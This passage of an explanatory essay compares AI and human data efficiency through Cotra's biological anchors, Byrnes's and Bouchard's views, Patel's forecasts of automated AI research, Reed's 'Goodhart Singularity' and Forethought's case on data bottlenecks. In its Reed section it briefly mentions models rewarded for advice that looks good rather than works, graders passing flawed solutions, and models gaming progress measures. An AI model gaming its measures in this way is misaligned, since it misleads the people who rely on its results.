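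The human figure is also little help in deciding how much training data is worth paying for. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never finish, and even if they did, they could work on only one project at a time. Patel points out that a company can train a model this way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. If a training run cost $1 billion and the model then handled 10 billion sessions, the training would add ten cents to the cost of each. A method that needed less text might therefore save the company very little per session.

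These arguments are strongest where data is plentiful. In a trade with a few hundred practitioners and no written records, a developer can't make up for poor data efficiency by collecting more data, so how quickly a human apprentice learns is useful evidence of what a machine might do.

### Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors

The best-known forecast based on human learning is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and began by asking how much computing it would take to train such a system. The answers, called biological anchors, use the brain to estimate the computing needed. The amount of data enters the estimate through how long the learner has to learn.

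The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn from about as much experience as a person. Cotra put the brain's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second and counted the first 32 years of life, or about a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra expected the first such machine to be less efficient than a brain, and raised the middle estimate about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷.

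The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the brain. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them as simple as a worm, with nervous systems doing around 10⁴ operations a second. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹ operations

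Cotra rounded this to 10⁴¹, about a hundred trillion times the adjusted lifetime figure. The gap between the two anchors measures how much it matters whether a developer has to recreate the human prior by brute force.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates that based the model's size on the brain but its data needs on the neural networks of the time. Cotra therefore thought it unlikely that machines would soon learn from as little data as people do. The overall forecast had a median of 2050, which Cotra moved to 2040 two years later.

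Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) objected that brains and computers use resources so differently that the consumption of one can't be used to estimate the needs of the other. He argued that a new method can cut the computing required by any amount, so a forecaster who doesn't know the method can't know how much computing it will need. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the biological anchors were meant to set rough bounds on the date of transformative AI rather than pinpoint it.

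Nuño Sempere (2022) questioned whether the evolution anchor was a bound. The anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. A developer who wanted to rerun evolution would also have to simulate the weather, the prey and the predators, which might take far more computing than the brains. Shulman and Bostrom's point about luck raises a similar problem, because a second run might not produce intelligent beings.

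Developers have since gone well past the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ operations. Kaplan gives 10²⁶ as a limit for most of this year's Claude models, which is a hundred times that figure and a tenth of the adjusted one. These models haven't yet changed the world on the scale Cotra had in mind, so 10²⁴ operations was too few for present methods. But they already do a good deal of AI research, which makes it hard to believe that 10⁴¹ will be needed. They were also trained on hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a person takes in, so the lifetime anchor has been a much better guide to computing than to data.

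### Byrnes, Bouchard and the "Dissolving" post

Steven Byrnes extends the ceiling reading to hardware. He thinks the brain uses a much better learning method that AI researchers haven't found. He guesses that once someone finds it, a system with human-level ability will need only "one consumer gaming GPU" (a graphics card for a home computer), both to train from scratch and to run at human speed.

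In the second half of that forecast, Byrnes says his low figure comes mainly from his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and less from data efficiency. A fast gaming card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision AI uses. If the brain performs 10¹⁵, as Cotra assumed, the card would take 180 years to do the computing a brain does in its first 18 years. His forecast therefore requires either that the brain's useful computing be far below the common estimate or that the new method use far less computing than the brain. Evidence that the brain can't do its job with so little computing would count against him, as would a present-day method that, simply made larger, learned an unfamiliar trade from a human amount of experience.

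Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same gap and concludes that human-level AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes has said he finds the two views compatible. Both writers think something fundamental is missing, but they disagree about how long it will take to find.

Bouchard's forecast depends on two assumptions beyond that shared belief. The first is that human-level AI requires human-like data efficiency, and the second is that if nobody knows how to achieve it today, that is a sign of a long wait. The second assumption is shaky because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers went from a new idea in reasoning models to a standard part of training at the leading companies within about a year, and a method for learning from less data could spread as quickly. A system that did most people's jobs while still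 needing a thousand times their data would refute the first assumption.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, the LessWrong post cited earlier for its vision and driving figures, rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share. Its author argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, between an educated person and a network that starts from nothing, or between a brain and a program small enough to fit in a car. The author expects the rest of the gap to close as developers combine methods they already roughly understand, such as learned simulations, replay, synthetic data and better ways to keep learning after training.

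Nearly all of these methods save data by using more computing, so the author expects that training a human-level system will take at least a thousand times more computing than the best gaming card can provide. Governments that hope to control advanced AI by tracking large stocks of chips will have nothing to track if Byrnes is right. If the author is right, they will be able to track the chips used for training, although a finished model might still run on a home computer.

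The post's case depends on the separate explanations adding up to the whole gap, and for language they don't yet. By a generous estimate, several measured methods together cut the data needed by a factor of 120. A model would still need more than 2,000 times as much language data as a person receives by age 18, and evidence from blind and deaf people makes it doubtful that sensory data accounts for the rest. But nobody has tried a brain-sized model with all the methods combined, as the post's author would point out. If such a model still needed thousands of times as much data as a person, Byrnes's view would be much more plausible.

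### Patel's change of mind

Patel has argued both that data efficiency is AI's central weakness and that superintelligence may be only a few years away. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes companies' efforts to train in one skill after another as a sign that they weren't close to a human-like learner, because the effort would be pointless if they were.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel expected AI companies to make a great deal of money despite the data gap, because many office tasks are common enough for AI to practise in advance. Patel expected jobs that regularly involve new problems to be harder, and was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. For those harder jobs, the companies planned to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. Patel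 left open whether that could work.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) predicts that AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

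The essay argues that AI research is much like the kind of mathematics that models do well. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that models can prove things but show little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI, where companies want training recipes that work and don't much care about theory. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining published ideas, which is the sort of search that models do well because they can run nonstop. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

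This doesn't show that the data gap has closed, and Patel doesn't claim it has. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can't do a video editor's job. But while Patel saw the gap in June as an obstacle that might delay automation, by November Patel expected it to be one of the problems that automated researchers would solve.

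That puts most of the weight on whether progress towards a human-like learner can be measured. Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that defining a measure that a model can't game is most of the work. Patel suggests several, including:

- the loss on text that the model hasn't seen;
- how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game;
- whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

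The last two directly test data efficiency, so they are more relevant than loss. Patel also argues that automated researchers could improve the training data, because pretraining text has recently improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning specialists can do that work without knowing accountancy or law.

The forecast would look wrong if AI took over most research at the leading companies and, a year or two later, models still needed hundreds of experts for each new skill. Strong scores on the proposed measures might not settle the question. Ege Erdil, who helped refit the Chinchilla formula, expects AIs in 2027 that can beat any video game on the Steam store, but his median date for full automation is still 2040. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029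 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI research will be automated but objects to the plan to automate it first. He argues that a learner, however efficient, can't learn from data that doesn't exist, and that there is no data for most valuable skills. As an example, he writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a Series B is a large early round of investment in a start-up).

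The web contains plenty of writing about such skills. Reed compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write persuasive advice on the board game Dominion, but its training has rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. Programming is the exception, because the code on the web is the work itself.

Reed argues that simulation won't fill the gap, because practice inside a data centre doesn't show whether a model is getting better at the real task. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions an automatic grader had passed. Some information can't be simulated even in principle, because it doesn't exist until customers decide what to buy.

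Reed therefore expects AI to become superhuman in most fields only by working in them, slowly and at great expense. The argument is convincing about facts, because computation alone can't determine, for example, what customers in Leeds will pay for a product that doesn't exist yet.

Reed's argument is less convincing about speed, because a human apprentice also starts with no data from the job and becomes useful within months. If a machine could learn from experience as fast as a person, putting it to work might take no longer than training new staff. Reed replies that automated researchers couldn't develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are modest evidence against this, since a model trained largely on text, code and problems with checkable answers learned the rules of new games in fewer moves than people. But those games have fixed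 goals and a clear end, unlike most of the work Reed has in mind.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the fullest answer to arguments like Reed's. It describes a scenario it calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems match human AI researchers and begin to improve AI software by themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. The essay distinguishes three kinds of data shortage and concludes that shortages would slow the explosion but not stop it.

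| Shortage | What the developer lacks | Example | Expected effect on the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind it already has | More Wikipedia articles | Not significant |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills it already has data on | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems | A one-time slowdown |
| Coverage | Data on skills and knowledge that its dataset leaves out | The steps in building a spreadsheet model, when it has only finished ones | A slowdown early on |

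Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens measures only the quantity of data, and Forethought worries less about a shortage of quantity than about other data shortages. Better software means getting the same ability from less computing and data, and researchers can reuse the same text across experiments.

Quality is harder, because developers now improve their data mostly by drawing on what people already know. They filter out bad web pages and pay former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best human experts, it will have nobody to copy and will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks it can, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a model can think for longer to produce better examples than it normally would.

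The coverage problem comes from AI's own discoveries. Today's models have learned a lot about the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a model that needs many examples wouldn't learn much from a single write-up. It might match people at using the old methods but fall behind them on the new ones. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". Developers could address it by generating many examples or by making models more data-efficient.

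Both problems lengthen each step, perhaps by half. If three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, they would instead take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress would still speed up. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

This depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. It might grow if each new method were further from anything people had written about. If it doubled with each step, steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would each take 12, and there would be no explosion. Forethought gives a reason to expect a constant handicap: nothing has been written about any new method when it arrives. But nobody has measured whether the handicap is constant. Developers could start now by checking how much worse their models are at using techniques invented after their training data ends, and whether the difference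 is growing.

The essay also describes an obstacle that might stop the explosion altogether. Some software improvements work well only in very large training runs, so they would be worth much less if the chip supply stayed fixed. Forethought classes this as a shortage of computing, not data. In November, Davidson concluded in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the effect is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and the size of training runs doesn't change much in that time.

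After the explosion, AI would still have to learn thousands of ordinary jobs, and the forecast for this stage depends directly on human data efficiency. Forethought calls people a "proof-of-concept" that a program could learn from as little data as they do. It expects automated researchers to reach that level through some mix of better training methods, better in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new approaches. Forethought is unsure whether better training from scratch would be enough, because it is unclear how much more data-efficient language models have become over time.

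Collecting the data for such a learner would be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would get more than 300 years of experience of that job. Companies might refuse to share what makes them special, but they could let an AI learn from their records on condition that nobody else used that AI. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year.

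Reed and Forethought agree that the data for most jobs is missing at the start. They disagree about whether a learning method developed on digital tasks would work on everything else. Forethought points out that a learning method transfers well even though a trained network transfers badly. A chess program can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method learned both games. Similarly, the human brain evolved in hunter-gatherers but can learn string theory, and researchers developed the transformer for text before using it for images, sound and robots.

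These examples are good evidence that a method can work in a new field, but weaker evidence that it will stay as data-efficient there. The transformer handles images, text and robot control, but it has needed enormous amounts of data for each. A method that learned new software from a few hours' use, and then learned to control an unfamiliar robot just as fast, would strongly support Forethought's view. If it needed thousands of hours with the robot, Reed's slower path would be more likely.
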